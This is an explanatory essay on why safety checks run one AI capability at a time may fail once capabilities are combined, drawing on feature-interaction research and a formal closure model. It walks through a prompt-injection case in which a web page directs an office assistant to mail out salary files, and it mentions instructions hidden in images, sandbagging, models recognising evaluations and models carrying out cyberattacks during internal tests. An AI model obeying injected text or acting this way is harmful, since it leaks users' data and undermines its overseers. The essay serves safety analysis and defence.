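# Why safety properties checked per capability may not survive capability integration

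## What does it mean to check a model's safety one capability at a time?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour one subject at a time. One group of testers measures how much a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Other groups use separate tests to measure whether it can break into computers, or whether it leaks personal data when it reads a user's files. Users, however, get a single model that answers biology questions, writes code, opens files and sends e-mail, often within one task. Whether the results for each ability hold for the combined system depends largely on how the abilities interact.

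A *capability* is something a system can do that a tester can examine on its own, such as reading files, writing code or understanding images. A *safety property* is a statement about what the system must not do, such as sending private data to an outsider. *Integration* means putting several capabilities into one system. *Composition* means inferring that the whole system has a property after establishing it for each part.

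In symbols, write S(C) for a system with the set of capabilities C, and P for the safety property. Separate testing gives evidence, for each capability c in C, that S({c}) satisfies P. What users need is that S(C) satisfies P. These are statements about different systems, and getting from one to the other takes a further premise about how the capabilities affect each other. (Software engineers have long studied the cases where that premise fails, under the name of feature interaction.)

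### An assistant that passes every check

One example is an office assistant, built on a language model, that can read the user's private files, read web pages and send messages. The relevant safety property is that no private data reaches an outsider.

The testers start with file reading. They ask the assistant to summarize contracts and payslips, and check that the answers appear only on the user's screen. The assistant passes because it has no way to contact anyone else during this test. To test web reading, they plant hostile pages containing text disguised as instructions to the assistant (an attack known as prompt injection). The assistant may obey some of these instructions, but nothing leaks because it has no access to private files and cannot send anything. To test message sending, they dictate messages, and the assistant passes again by sending each one to the right person with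 nothing added.

Now the developer switches on all three. The user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to open the salary folder and mail its contents to a certain address. The web tool delivers the text, the file tool opens the folder, and the message tool sends the contents to the address it was given. Every tool works as it did under test, but the salaries have leaked. Removing any one of the three tools would stop this leak, so each check passed partly because the other capabilities were absent. This follows from the example alone, though researchers have also measured failures of this sort in working agents.

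Here the capabilities meet at an interface, a visible point where one component passes data to another. An engineer can log or filter what crosses it, and can also make the assistant ask the user before any message leaves.

Some months later the developer trains the same model to understand images. This is a different form of integration because it changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that produce all of its behaviour. In tests, the assistant describes photographs correctly and refuses harmful requests about them. But an attacker can now put an instruction inside a picture, where a filter built for text may miss it. The training may also have changed how the assistant treats instructions in ordinary text, even though nobody changed the file, web or message tools. The developer should rerun the old tests, since their results came from the old weights, but there is no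 separate connection between image understanding and caution about web pages that the developer could monitor.

Most real assistants contain both forms. For example, a web tool passes a screenshot to the model through an interface, and the model interprets it using its shared weights.

A visible interface helps, but it does not by itself make a system easy to take apart. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) borrow a comparison from earlier work on AI supply chains, in which a cook can pick an ingredient out of a salad but not out of a blended soup. They say chains of AI services often behave like the soup because of loops, conditional steps and repeated calls. In their hypothetical example, which involves no attacker, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages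 about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to a crisis. The result is a formal report about ordinary stress. The added messages made the remark look much more serious, so although one could blame the classifier, testing it on remarks alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Proof, bound and passed test

"It passed its check" can mean things of very different strength.

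A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. The file tool in the example is an ordinary program, and an engineer could prove that it contains no code that opens a network connection. That proof remains valid after integration, but the message tool can open a connection, so the proof no longer ensures that the salary data stays in the building.

Tests can give a statistical upper bound on how often something goes wrong. If testers draw n requests at random from real user requests and see no leak, then with 95% confidence the true leak rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. A thousand clean trials give a bound of about 0.3%. This bound holds only for the distribution that the testers sampled, and integration changes that distribution. They tested the message tool on text that users dictated, but it now also receives text that strangers wrote on web pages. The bound also doesn't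 cover attackers, because they don't pick requests at random.

Unless a test's inputs are randomly sampled, passing it shows only that the system behaved acceptably on the inputs somebody tried. Tests of dangerous abilities have a further difficulty, since a safety argument needs an upper bound on what the model can do and a test on which the model succeeds gives only a lower bound. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this difficulty with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. To get a quick upper bound, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR could not establish the bound without more hard tasks. It relied instead on the general trend in capabilities and some information from Anthropic, and judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier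 research projects lasting several weeks. This expert judgement may well have been right, but one cannot add it to another expert judgement as one can add two error rates.

### How developers divide the work

In their safety frameworks, developers mostly use "capability" to mean an area of dangerous ability, or risk domain, which is broader than an ability like reading files. The logical problem is the same for both meanings of the word.

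The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has three such domains, called Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached a "High" or a "Critical" level. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also describes five Research Categories, which could cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and handles it through other policies.

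Each domain has its own safeguards. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, for outside release, safeguards against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity triggers those and probably also, for large-scale internal use, safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). A High rating in self-improvement triggers only security controls. The release decision is therefore roughly a checklist with one line for each domain. None of the eight categories covers combinations of capabilities, although two of the Research Categories come close. One is deliberate underperformance, which does harm mostly by making the results in all the other domains wrong. The other is the ability to undermine safeguards, which matters because of whatever those safeguards were preventing.

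An earlier version of the framework folded the domains into a single grade. Under the 2023 beta, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and would develop further only those at "high" or below. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o (a system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model) applied the scheme. The company rated the model low on cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, medium on persuasion, and therefore medium overall. The overall grade was the highest grade in any one domain:

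R = max(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄).

Using the highest grade is more careful than using an average, which would let three low grades hide a high one. But it also assumes that having several abilities together is no more dangerous than having the worst of them alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four domains each carried an independent 1% chance of a severe incident in a year. The chance of at least one incident would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, but the maximum would still be 1%. OpenAI's grades were levels of ability, not probabilities, so this arithmetic may not apply to them directly. A harder problem for the rule is harm that combines abilities from two domains. A model with modest hacking skill and a modest talent for persuasion might talk an employee into giving up a password and then do something simple with it. Neither grade would cover that risk unless one of the tests included the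 combination.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also organized by domain. It sets separate "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, and its approach to misalignment is more exploratory.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three threat models and rates each one separately. According to the essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, they are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how the ratings changed since the previous report. Misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in that rating because models had saturated its best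 task-based tests, scoring too near the top for the tests to tell them apart.

*Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed its misalignment rating because of recent security incidents in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Evidence that seems to belong to the cybersecurity domain therefore changed the rating in another, which raises doubts about how separate the domains are. There was also a dispute about which part of the system had failed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming a misconfiguration rather than the model's goals, and had later walked the letter back. A capable model and a badly configured environment may cause a failure in combination, so the blame probably doesn't have to fall on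 only one of them.

For misalignment, Anthropic comes closer to explicit composition. Its *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that "threat modeling is sufficient". An unforeseen combination of capabilities would make the last claim false.

The third claim in the list is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the current alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, and a review of the processes that produced the current models, each suggest only that it is "somewhat unlikely". None of these alone supports "very unlikely", but together they can, as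 long as they could not all be wrong for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. That would directly weaken the alignment assessment, and presumably also some of the experience with earlier models.

### Does anyone test the combination?

In one sense, testers constantly check safety one capability at a time. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed a single domain, AI research and development. It worked mainly from what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. One of them, Sunlight, requires an agent to carry out open-ended research and write a report on it, so the agent must plan, read and write in the same run.

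A task like Sunlight therefore exercises several abilities together, but its result is a judgement about one domain. To learn what the combination adds, testers would have to run the same task with one ability switched off and compare the results. They would need a different kind of task to learn whether the combination is safe, one in which the safety property could fail, such as the example with the web page and the salary folder.

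Neumann and Singh find the same gap across the field. They argue that many evaluations examine the underlying model or individual components separately, with little attention to how components reinforce or counteract each other. Auditors who test the finished application do observe the combined behaviour, but they test it as a black box, so they cannot trace which interaction caused a failure or who should repair it. The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not count evaluations, so it supports a claim about many evaluations but not all of them.

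### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic asked METR for an external review of the misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

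The METR reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, in agreement with Anthropic's report. But according to Mowshowitz's summary of the review, METR questioned the report's methodology.

When capabilities are combined, the reasons for a low rating matter more than the rating, and Anthropic's eight claims rest on more than one kind of reason. The first claim is about what the models can do covertly, and the third is about what they are inclined to do. If a model is safe because it will not do harm, that may or may not remain true after it gains a new ability, and one can investigate which. But a model that is safe because it *cannot* do enough harm has to be checked again with each new ability. The assistant without a message tool was safe for this second reason.

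Outside reviewers also examined the risks one domain at a time. METR reviewed the automated-research section separately, with much more access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

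### A finer division: Singapore's list for agents

Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, applies the capability-by-capability method to agents, at about the level of detail used for the office assistant. Its *Capability Risks* lists 45 risks and assigns each to one of fifteen capabilities. GovTech groups the capabilities as cognitive (such as planning), interaction (such as internet access and official communications) and operational (such as code execution and file management). A separate part of the framework covers the baseline components that all agents have.

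The list places the office assistant's relevant risks under three capabilities. File and data management includes exposure of sensitive data and prompt injection through malicious files. Internet access includes prompt injection through malicious websites, and official communications includes sending sensitive data to recipients. Every step of the salary leak is therefore on the list, but there is no entry for the steps in combination.

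GovTech's table has separate entries for two risks that were part of the same attack. As evidence for the exposure of data from files, it cites a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without the user clicking anything. As evidence for the neighbouring risk, prompt injection through files, it cites an analysis of EchoLeak, which is the same vulnerability.

GovTech covers image input less well. For multimodal understanding and generation, it lists the same six risks, word for word, as for natural language: undesirable content, unqualified advice, controversial content, personal information, falsehoods and copyrighted material. All six concern what the system produces, and none covers instructions hidden in a picture. A team that added images to its assistant and worked through the new entries would test the pictures' content but could miss hidden instructions,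 unless it also went back to the prompt injection entries under its older capabilities and read them as covering images.

### Why developers divide the work this way

There are still good reasons to test one capability at a time. When a model fails a test on biological weapons, the developer knows which capability is the problem and which safeguard to strengthen, and can run the same test on the next model to compare. Failures of a whole system are much harder to interpret, as Neumann and Singh's point about black boxes implies. The domains also need different experts. A virologist can judge whether an answer would help somebody culture a pathogen, but has no special insight into network intrusion. And some dangers lie mainly in one domain, so testing that domain thoroughly is the best use of testers' time.

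Combinations of capabilities also far outnumber the capabilities themselves. GovTech's fifteen capabilities need fifteen separate checks, but they form 105 pairs, 455 triples, and 32,767 combinations of any size. A team that spent one working day on each combination would finish the pairs in about five months, but would need about 130 years to test the full set for one version of one system.

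## What is the feature interaction problem?

Telephone companies faced this problem long before AI developers did. In the 1960s, computers began to control telephone switches, so companies could offer new services by adding software. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) dates telephone features from that change. A *feature* is an increment of functionality, usually with a single purpose, such as call forwarding or voice mail. Customers subscribe to the features they want and can turn many of them on and off themselves.

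Different developers usually wrote these features, at different times. In *Feature Interaction*, a review of the telephone research, Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) write that a team normally tests its feature alone, or with one particular service, before the company adds it to a network that already has many others. By the end of the 1980s, adding a feature took a lot of work. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), from Bell Labs, describes going through the existing features one by one. One resulting rule is that Automatic Callback must not start if the busy person has Call Waiting, unless somebody is already waiting.

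In the same year, Bowen and colleagues described the feature interaction problem in a conference paper on telephone systems. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Feature Interactions* (2014), the report of a research seminar, calls the industry's situation at the time a crisis. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, attribute the crisis to complexity. The features ran on equipment from many manufacturers, across the networks of different providers, and no developer could keep all of it in mind. Engineers kept dividing the work because they had no other way to build such systems, and this mostly worked. Researchers started a workshop series in 1992 on the cases where it didn't, and by the time of *Feature Interactions in Software and Communication Systems X* (2009) the series covered all kinds of software.

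### Base plus features

Zave writes a system organized by features as

B + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + …

B is the base, such as an ordinary call between two people. Each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever operation combines them. Zave defines a *feature interaction* as any way in which one or more features modify or influence another in determining what the whole system does.

The standard example is call waiting combined with call forwarding on busy. A subscriber who has both is on the phone when another call comes in. Call waiting should hold the new caller on the line, and forwarding should send the same call to another number. Whichever happens, the other feature has not done what the subscriber signed up for.

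The plus sign is a little misleading, because the order of features can matter, unlike the order of terms in a sum. Kästner and colleagues give an example from the blogging software WordPress. One plugin replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and another turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the last two characters of the weather tag, so the weather plugin finds no tag and readers see "[:weather" followed by a smiley. Both plugins work if the weather plugin runs first.

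Better plugin descriptions might not have prevented this. If every description assumed that its plugin received the author's original text, no two plugins could work on the same post. If the descriptions instead allowed for any earlier change, they would guarantee nothing about the text the author wrote.

### How a blocked caller gets through

Two features that compete for the same call are fairly easy to spot once somebody compares their descriptions. Other interactions are harder to see. In one of Zave's examples, Carol has blocked all calls from Alice, and Bob is forwarding all of his calls to Carol.

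1. Alice dials Bob. The call has Alice's address as its source and Bob's as its target.
2. Bob's forwarding feature sends the call on to Carol. It also replaces the source address with Bob's, on the grounds that Bob is responsible for this leg of the call.
3. Carol's blocking feature looks for the source address on her list of blocked callers. The address is now Bob's, and Bob is not on the list.
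4. Carol's phone rings, and the caller is Alice.

The blocking check ran when it should have, used the right list and gave the right answer for the address it received, but that address didn't identify the caller. A test of blocking alone would keep passing, because without forwarding the source address always belongs to the caller. Forwarding also worked as its designers intended when it changed the address to record who was responsible for the connection. The two features conflicted because blocking used the same address to tell who was calling.

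The change of address also breaks Call Return. If Carol misses the call and uses Call Return, the network dials Bob, whose forwarding sends the call back to Carol.

Engineers could repair this case by sending both addresses with the call, but some combinations have no such repair. Calder and colleagues describe a subscriber, A, whose screening feature blocks outgoing calls to C. A calls B, who is busy and has calls forwarded to C when that happens. The network must either connect A to C, which violates A's screening, or block the call, which violates B's forwarding.

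### The formal statement

Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh (2008), in *Feature interaction*, a survey concerned mainly with security, give the problem a general form. It uses three terms for each feature. The *specification* S is a statement of what the feature does, precise enough to settle whether a given behaviour is correct. The context W is the part of the world that the feature relies on or acts on, and the requirement R is what the feature is supposed to achieve. Two teams working separately establish that

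W₁, S₁ ⊨ R₁  and  W₂, S₂ ⊨ R₂,

where ⊨ means that what stands on the left guarantees what stands on the right. The company would like to conclude that the two features together meet both requirements:

W₁, W₂, S₁ ∥ S₂ ⊨ R₁ ∧ R₂,

where ∥ means "running alongside" and ∧ means "and". This may fail when the two contexts have something in common. In the survey's example, a house has a security feature that records burglars and an entertainment feature that records television programmes, and both use the same recorder. The entertainment feature is recording the news from seven to eight. If a burglar breaks in at half past seven, the security feature can't record anything. With two recorders, or a burglar who came at nine, both features would have worked.

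In the telephone case, the shared item is the source address. Blocking relies on the assumption that this address belongs to the caller, and forwarding makes that assumption false. The statement about blocking is still true, but only under an assumption that no longer holds. The office assistant's file test failed to carry over in much the same way, because its result depended on the assistant having no way to send a message.

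Zave's definition covers every kind of influence. A narrower one, from Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, covers only failures, and defines them relative to a specification φ. Features f₁, …, fₙ interact if

f₁ • … • fₙ ⊭ φ,

meaning that the system composed of them violates φ, and if no smaller group of the same features already interacts. Removing any one of the features then removes the interaction. An interaction that takes k features is a *k-way* interaction, which these researchers count as order k − 1. The salary leak is therefore three-way, or of order two.

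### Hall's study of email

People around the world write email software, and they may share only a message format and a delivery protocol. Hall, of AT&T, studied ten common email features, including encryption, forwarding, filtering and automatic replies, using formal models, simulation and a good deal of human intuition. The full study, published in 2005, lists 27 interactions.

Hall also worked out the most natural way to repair the unwanted behaviour, which required revising nine of the ten features. The developers could make these revisions only after combining the features and finding the interactions. Email was by then an old and fairly mature technology, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the problem.

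Calder and Miller (2003), in *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email*, checked five of the features with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. Each feature had its intended property when it ran alone, but in pairs the features produced eight interactions. One of these involved only the forwarding feature and occurred when two users forwarded their mail to each other. Hall had reported conflicts between all the same pairs, but only where the features belonged to different users, while three of the eight interactions occurred within one user's own mail.

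#### Encryption and forwarding

Suppose Alice sends Bob an encrypted message while Bob's mail program forwards all his mail to Carol. The program encrypts outgoing mail if it has the recipient's public key, the code needed to encrypt a message for that person. It has no key for Carol, so it forwards Alice's message in plain text, and anybody watching the network can read it.

In *Feature-Aware Verification*, Apel, Speidel and colleagues (2011) wrote the rule that this breaks as a small monitor attached to the encryption feature. The monitor records whether a message is encrypted when it arrives, and reports an error if an encrypted message leaves in plain text. The rule does not mention forwarding, so the encryption team could have written it without knowing about that feature. With local rules like this one, the researchers found nine of Hall's interactions in their own version of the email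 program, and one that Hall had not listed. In the new one, Bob's program forwards an encrypted message to somebody who cannot decrypt it, so his forwarding can go wrong whether the message leaves encrypted or in plain text.

Calder and Miller's list does not include the plain-text leak, probably because forwarding in their model never alters a message. A search for interactions can find only those that can occur in the model of the features.

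#### Automatic replies

Automatic replies can reveal private information as well. In one of Zave's examples, Bob writes to Alice anonymously through a remailer, a service that forwards mail while hiding the user's real address. Bob then goes on holiday and turns on automatic replies. When Alice writes to the anonymous address, the remailer forwards her message to Bob's real one, and the automatic reply goes directly to Alice with Bob's real address on it.

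The case of automatic replies and group mail is different. Nhlabatsi and colleagues explain it with a university mailing list that sends each incoming message to all postgraduate students. One student, Armstrong, is on holiday and has automatic replies switched on. When somebody writes to the list, Armstrong's copy triggers a reply to the list's address instead of the original sender. The list sends that reply to every student, including Armstrong, which triggers another reply, and the loop continues until somebody stops it.

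Both features met their requirements, since the list distributed every message it received and the automatic reply answered every message that arrived. In the notation above, R₁ ∧ R₂ is true. The system is still unacceptable because it breaks a third requirement, belonging to neither feature, that one message should not produce endless mail. A team that checked each feature against its own requirements, even in the combined system, would find nothing wrong.

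A stricter requirement for automatic replies might have stopped the loop. In Calder and Miller's version, the feature answers each sender only once, which would probably end the loop after one round. Developers can sometimes add a missing requirement to one of the features, but someone must first foresee the loop or choose the right rule for another reason.

The office assistant's rule against leaking private data is also a requirement of this kind, since it belongs to no single tool.

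### Interactions that people want

Many feature interactions are useful, and some are the reason for having the features at all. Zave strongly objects to the way most of the research literature treats interactions as faults. For example, a doctor calls a patient from home, and an identification feature displays the doctor's professional number instead of the home number. The patient calls back after the doctor has gone out. Because the call goes to the professional number, a "Find Me" feature can locate the doctor and connect the call, which neither feature could have done alone.

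Zave's more technical example concerns what a telephone system does when a line is busy. It might forward the call, offer voice mail or try again later. Suppose each treatment has a priority and a condition under which it applies, and the system carries out only the applicable treatment with the highest priority. If treatments B₁ and B₂ both apply and B₂ ranks higher, B₁ does nothing, although its own description calls for it to act. This is an interaction by Zave's definition, and the designers wanted it because it lets them add B₂ without changing B₁. Without priorities, they would have to change B₁'s condition from E₁ to "E₁ and not E₂", where E₂ is B₂'s condition, and change it again for every later treatment that should take precedence.

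Sometimes the same behaviour is right in one situation and wrong in another. For example, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, a call for Alice should go through to Carol's phone, because that is where Bob is. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should not go to Carol, because Carol is Bob's secretary and Alice's callers want Alice. The settings are identical in both situations, so nobody could tell from them alone whether the interaction is a fault.

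Nhlabatsi and colleagues describe a feature interaction that makes a car less secure. An alarm feature keeps the doors locked, and a crash feature unlocks them after an impact on the front bumper so that passengers can get out. A thief can therefore open the car by hitting the bumper with a hammer. After a real crash, though, the crash feature should override the alarm.

Some interactions are useful, so the aim is not to remove them all. An office assistant whose tools could not affect one another could not read a web page and then write a message about it. Zave divides the task into detecting possible interactions, telling good from bad, preventing the bad and enabling the good. Whether an interaction is good or bad is often a matter of opinion. Zave writes that a feature combination is certainly bad if it breaks a well-established principle for the whole system, but that telephony had few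 such principles. Safety properties are principles of this kind, so the judgement should be easier for them if somebody has stated the property precisely.

### From telephones to software product lines

A *software product line* is a family of programs that share some features and differ in others. The company writes each feature once and gives customers different selections. With telephones, the combination of features depended on what people subscribed to and switched on, while in a product line it may be fixed when the company builds the program. In both cases, a customer can end up with a combination that nobody has tried.

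Researchers turned Hall's email system into a product line of this sort, and it became a standard test case. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) describes it as a basic mail program with seven optional features and ten known unwanted interactions. In the version by Apel, Speidel and colleagues, the rules for combining features allow 40 different products. Real systems can be far larger. The Linux kernel release that Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues examined had 9,102 configurable features in about six million lines of code.

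When a program is built from optional pieces, features can also interact by being absent. *WIFI* (Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a talk on what counts as a feature interaction, includes a small program for handling networks of points and connecting lines. One option gives each line a weight, and another gives it a direction. The code for lines without a direction compares their weights. If a customer chooses neither option, the code refers to weights that do not exist, and the program will not compile. Choosing either option removes that error. The definition with φ excludes such cases because it considers only features that are present.

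Not all solutions from telephony worked in other systems. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's report, the most successful ones were architectures that made features act one after another, which suited telephone calls because the parties communicated over a mostly serial connection. In cars, features act in parallel, and in Linux, the choice of features determines which code goes into the program.

Unlike the features of a product line, the apps on a phone have no single owner who can list them. The talk by Böhm and colleagues describes a case from 2012 in which a parent had carefully tested a baby monitor app that could call any phone number, and had used it for months. Then Skype, which had been on the same phone for years, updated itself. After that, the phone asked before every outgoing call whether to make it through Skype, and when the phone was left next to the baby, nobody would be there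 to answer.

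## When does the safety of the parts carry over to the whole?

The examples from telephones, email and phone apps show that parts can pass their own checks and still fail together, but they don't show when to expect this. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a mathematical model of AI systems that is simple enough to work out when it happens. The model deals with *conjunctive dependencies*, in which several capabilities together enable something that none of them enables alone.

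### Capabilities, rules and closure

The model consists of a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule has premises and results, and a system that has all the premises gains the results. The *closure* of a set A of capabilities, written cl(A), is everything that A leads to. It is built by starting with A and repeatedly adding the results of every rule whose premises are present, until nothing new appears.

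Spera's example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities: understanding the traveller's request and retrieving their profile.

1. Understanding the request unlocks flight search, hotel search and a visa check.
2. The two searches and the profile together unlock price optimisation.
3. Price optimisation unlocks hotel booking and, together with the visa check, flight booking.
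4. The two bookings together unlock the itinerary. Flight booking alone unlocks insurance, and hotel booking alone unlocks tips about local activities.
5. Both bookings and the insurance together unlock a discounted package.

The closure therefore has twelve members. The request alone would lead only to the two searches and the visa check, and the profile alone would lead to nothing further.

Some points in the model are forbidden, such as leaking private data. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains no forbidden point.

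Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and three points are enough to prove it. Let the capabilities be u₁, u₂ and f, let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁},  cl({u₂}) = {u₂},  cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Neither u₁ nor u₂ leads to f by itself, so each is safe, but the two together are not.

Spera presents this as the first formal proof for combinations of AI capabilities, but acknowledges that logicians and security engineers have long known the phenomenon. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), translates the whole model into Datalog, a database language built from if-then rules, where the counterexample is a program with a single rule. The mathematics is easy, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often real systems contain such rules. Spera found them in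 about 43% of 900 records of tool use.

### Rules with one premise

Now suppose that every rule has exactly one premise. Take any capability in the closure of A ∪ B and trace it back. One earlier capability produced it, another produced that one, and so on until the chain reaches a capability that was there at the start. That capability belongs to A or to B, so the whole chain lies in cl(A) or in cl(B). Therefore

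cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B).

If neither closure on the right contains a forbidden point, the closure on the left doesn't either, and safety carries over. (Spera states the equality only for closures that do not overlap, but the argument does not need that condition.)

In such a system, testing each capability separately works because every danger comes from a single capability. If web reading alone could leak the salaries, a thorough test of web reading alone could find the leak.

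### Minimal unsafe sets

An unsafe set is *minimal* if removing any one member makes it safe. For the office assistant, file reading, web reading and message sending form a minimal unsafe set. Every unsafe set contains a minimal unsafe set, because we can keep removing members until removing any other would make the set safe. A combined system is therefore unsafe exactly when it has every capability in some minimal unsafe set.

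Safety carries over to every union of safe sets exactly when each minimal unsafe set has only one member. In that case, any unsafe union contains a capability that is unsafe by itself, so the part it came from was already unsafe. If some minimal unsafe set has two or more members, it can be split into two safe sets whose union is unsafe. A system may therefore have many rules with several premises, as the travel assistant does, and still allow separate checks, provided those rules create no new route to anything forbidden.

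An engineer who knew the minimal unsafe sets could also block them while the system runs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves a theorem about this approach for AI agents. A controller outside the model records which types of action the agent has taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination. If, for every bad outcome, the list of prohibitions includes at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a bad outcome. Prohibiting the combination of reading the web and sending messages in one session would prevent the salary leak, but it would also stop harmless messages about web pages. The theorem assumes that the list is complete, and completing it is probably most of the work.

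### Errors in Spera's paper

Several of the paper's other results are wrong. For example, Spera measures the gain from adding capabilities by how much the closure grows, and claims that this gain is *submodular*, meaning that giving the system other capabilities first never increases what a new one adds. The three-point example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, adding u₁ alone gains 1 point, adding u₂ alone gains 1, and adding both gains 3, so u₂ adds 1 point if u₁ is absent and 2 if it is present.

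Spera's proof treats closure size as a rank function, which would give it diminishing returns, but closure size does not have this property in general. It does when every rule has one premise, because the closure of a set of capabilities is then the union of their individual closures, which may overlap. The property fails when several capabilities jointly unlock something that none of them unlocks alone, which is the case the paper is about.

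The paper uses submodularity to justify a greedy procedure that always adds the capability with the largest immediate gain. For a fixed number of additions, this is supposed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose two capabilities each unlock one further capability, while u₁ and u₂ unlock nothing separately but a hundred more capabilities together. With two additions allowed, the greedy procedure picks the first two capabilities and gains 4, whereas picking u₁ and u₂ would have gained 102. A safety team that ranked capabilities by what each adds alone would likewise put u₁ and u₂ near the bottom.

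To decide whether a given set is minimally unsafe, it is enough to compute the closure of the set, then compute it again with each member removed in turn. For a set of twenty capabilities that takes 21 closures, and Spera's own algorithm computes each one quickly. This contradicts Spera's claim that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still be slow, because there may be a huge number of them. If an attack has twenty steps and either of two tools can perform each step, the forty tools form more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

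The paper's map of what an agent can safely acquire also has a gap. Its proof of completeness assumes that every safe addition is the last missing premise of some rule. In the three-point example, adding u₁ to an empty system is safe, but the only rule is still missing two premises at that point.

None of these errors affects the main theorem, whose proof needs only the definition of closure.

### Pairwise graphs and pairwise tests

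A tester who switches on u₁ and u₂ together will see f, so testing capabilities in pairs catches this failure. Spera stresses that the failure cannot occur in a "pairwise graph", but that term refers to a diagram in which each arrow leads from one capability to one other, not to testing in pairs.

Pairwise tests miss rules with three premises, such as the one in the salary leak. If f requires u₁, u₂ and u₃ together, the closure of any two of them is just those two, so all three single tests and all three pair tests pass.

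In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in agents that revise their own harness based on experience. The harness is the software around the language model, including its memory, standing instructions and tools. In the paper's example of a two-way failure, one update adds Bob to the group that may use the bank accounts, and another adds a new account to memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

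To test for three-way failures, the researchers ran the agent with none of three updates, each alone, each pair, and all three. They kept a triple only if the agent stayed safe and useful in all seven smaller combinations. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, 15 of the 138 remaining triples (about 11%) failed when all three updates were present. On a broader set, Agent Security Bench, 3 of 578 (about 0.5%) did. Nobody had designed the updates to cause harm. The two rates are too far apart to suggest a typical figure, but they show that triples can fail in practice after every pair has passed.

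### When a capability is also a safeguard

In Spera's model, adding a capability never makes a system safer, because a larger starting set never has a smaller closure. As Spera writes in the follow-up, safety "can only be lost, never gained". But real systems often have capabilities that protect them.

Suppose the developer of the office assistant adds a fourth capability, which shows the user every outgoing message and its recipient and waits for approval. An attentive user would then stop the salary leak, so the system is safe with all four capabilities but unsafe without the approval step. No list of rules in Spera's model can represent this case, because in the model every subset of a safe set is safe. A developer who relied on the model might test the full product and then release a cheaper version without the approval step, believing that the tests covered it.

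The model can be partly repaired by treating the lack of a safeguard as a capability. "Sending without approval" then becomes a premise of the leak, and adding the approval step removes that premise. But this requires knowing in advance which capabilities protect against which harms, and some capabilities protect against one harm while making another possible. For example, an assistant that understands images may recognise a forged login page, but it may also obey an instruction hidden in a photograph.

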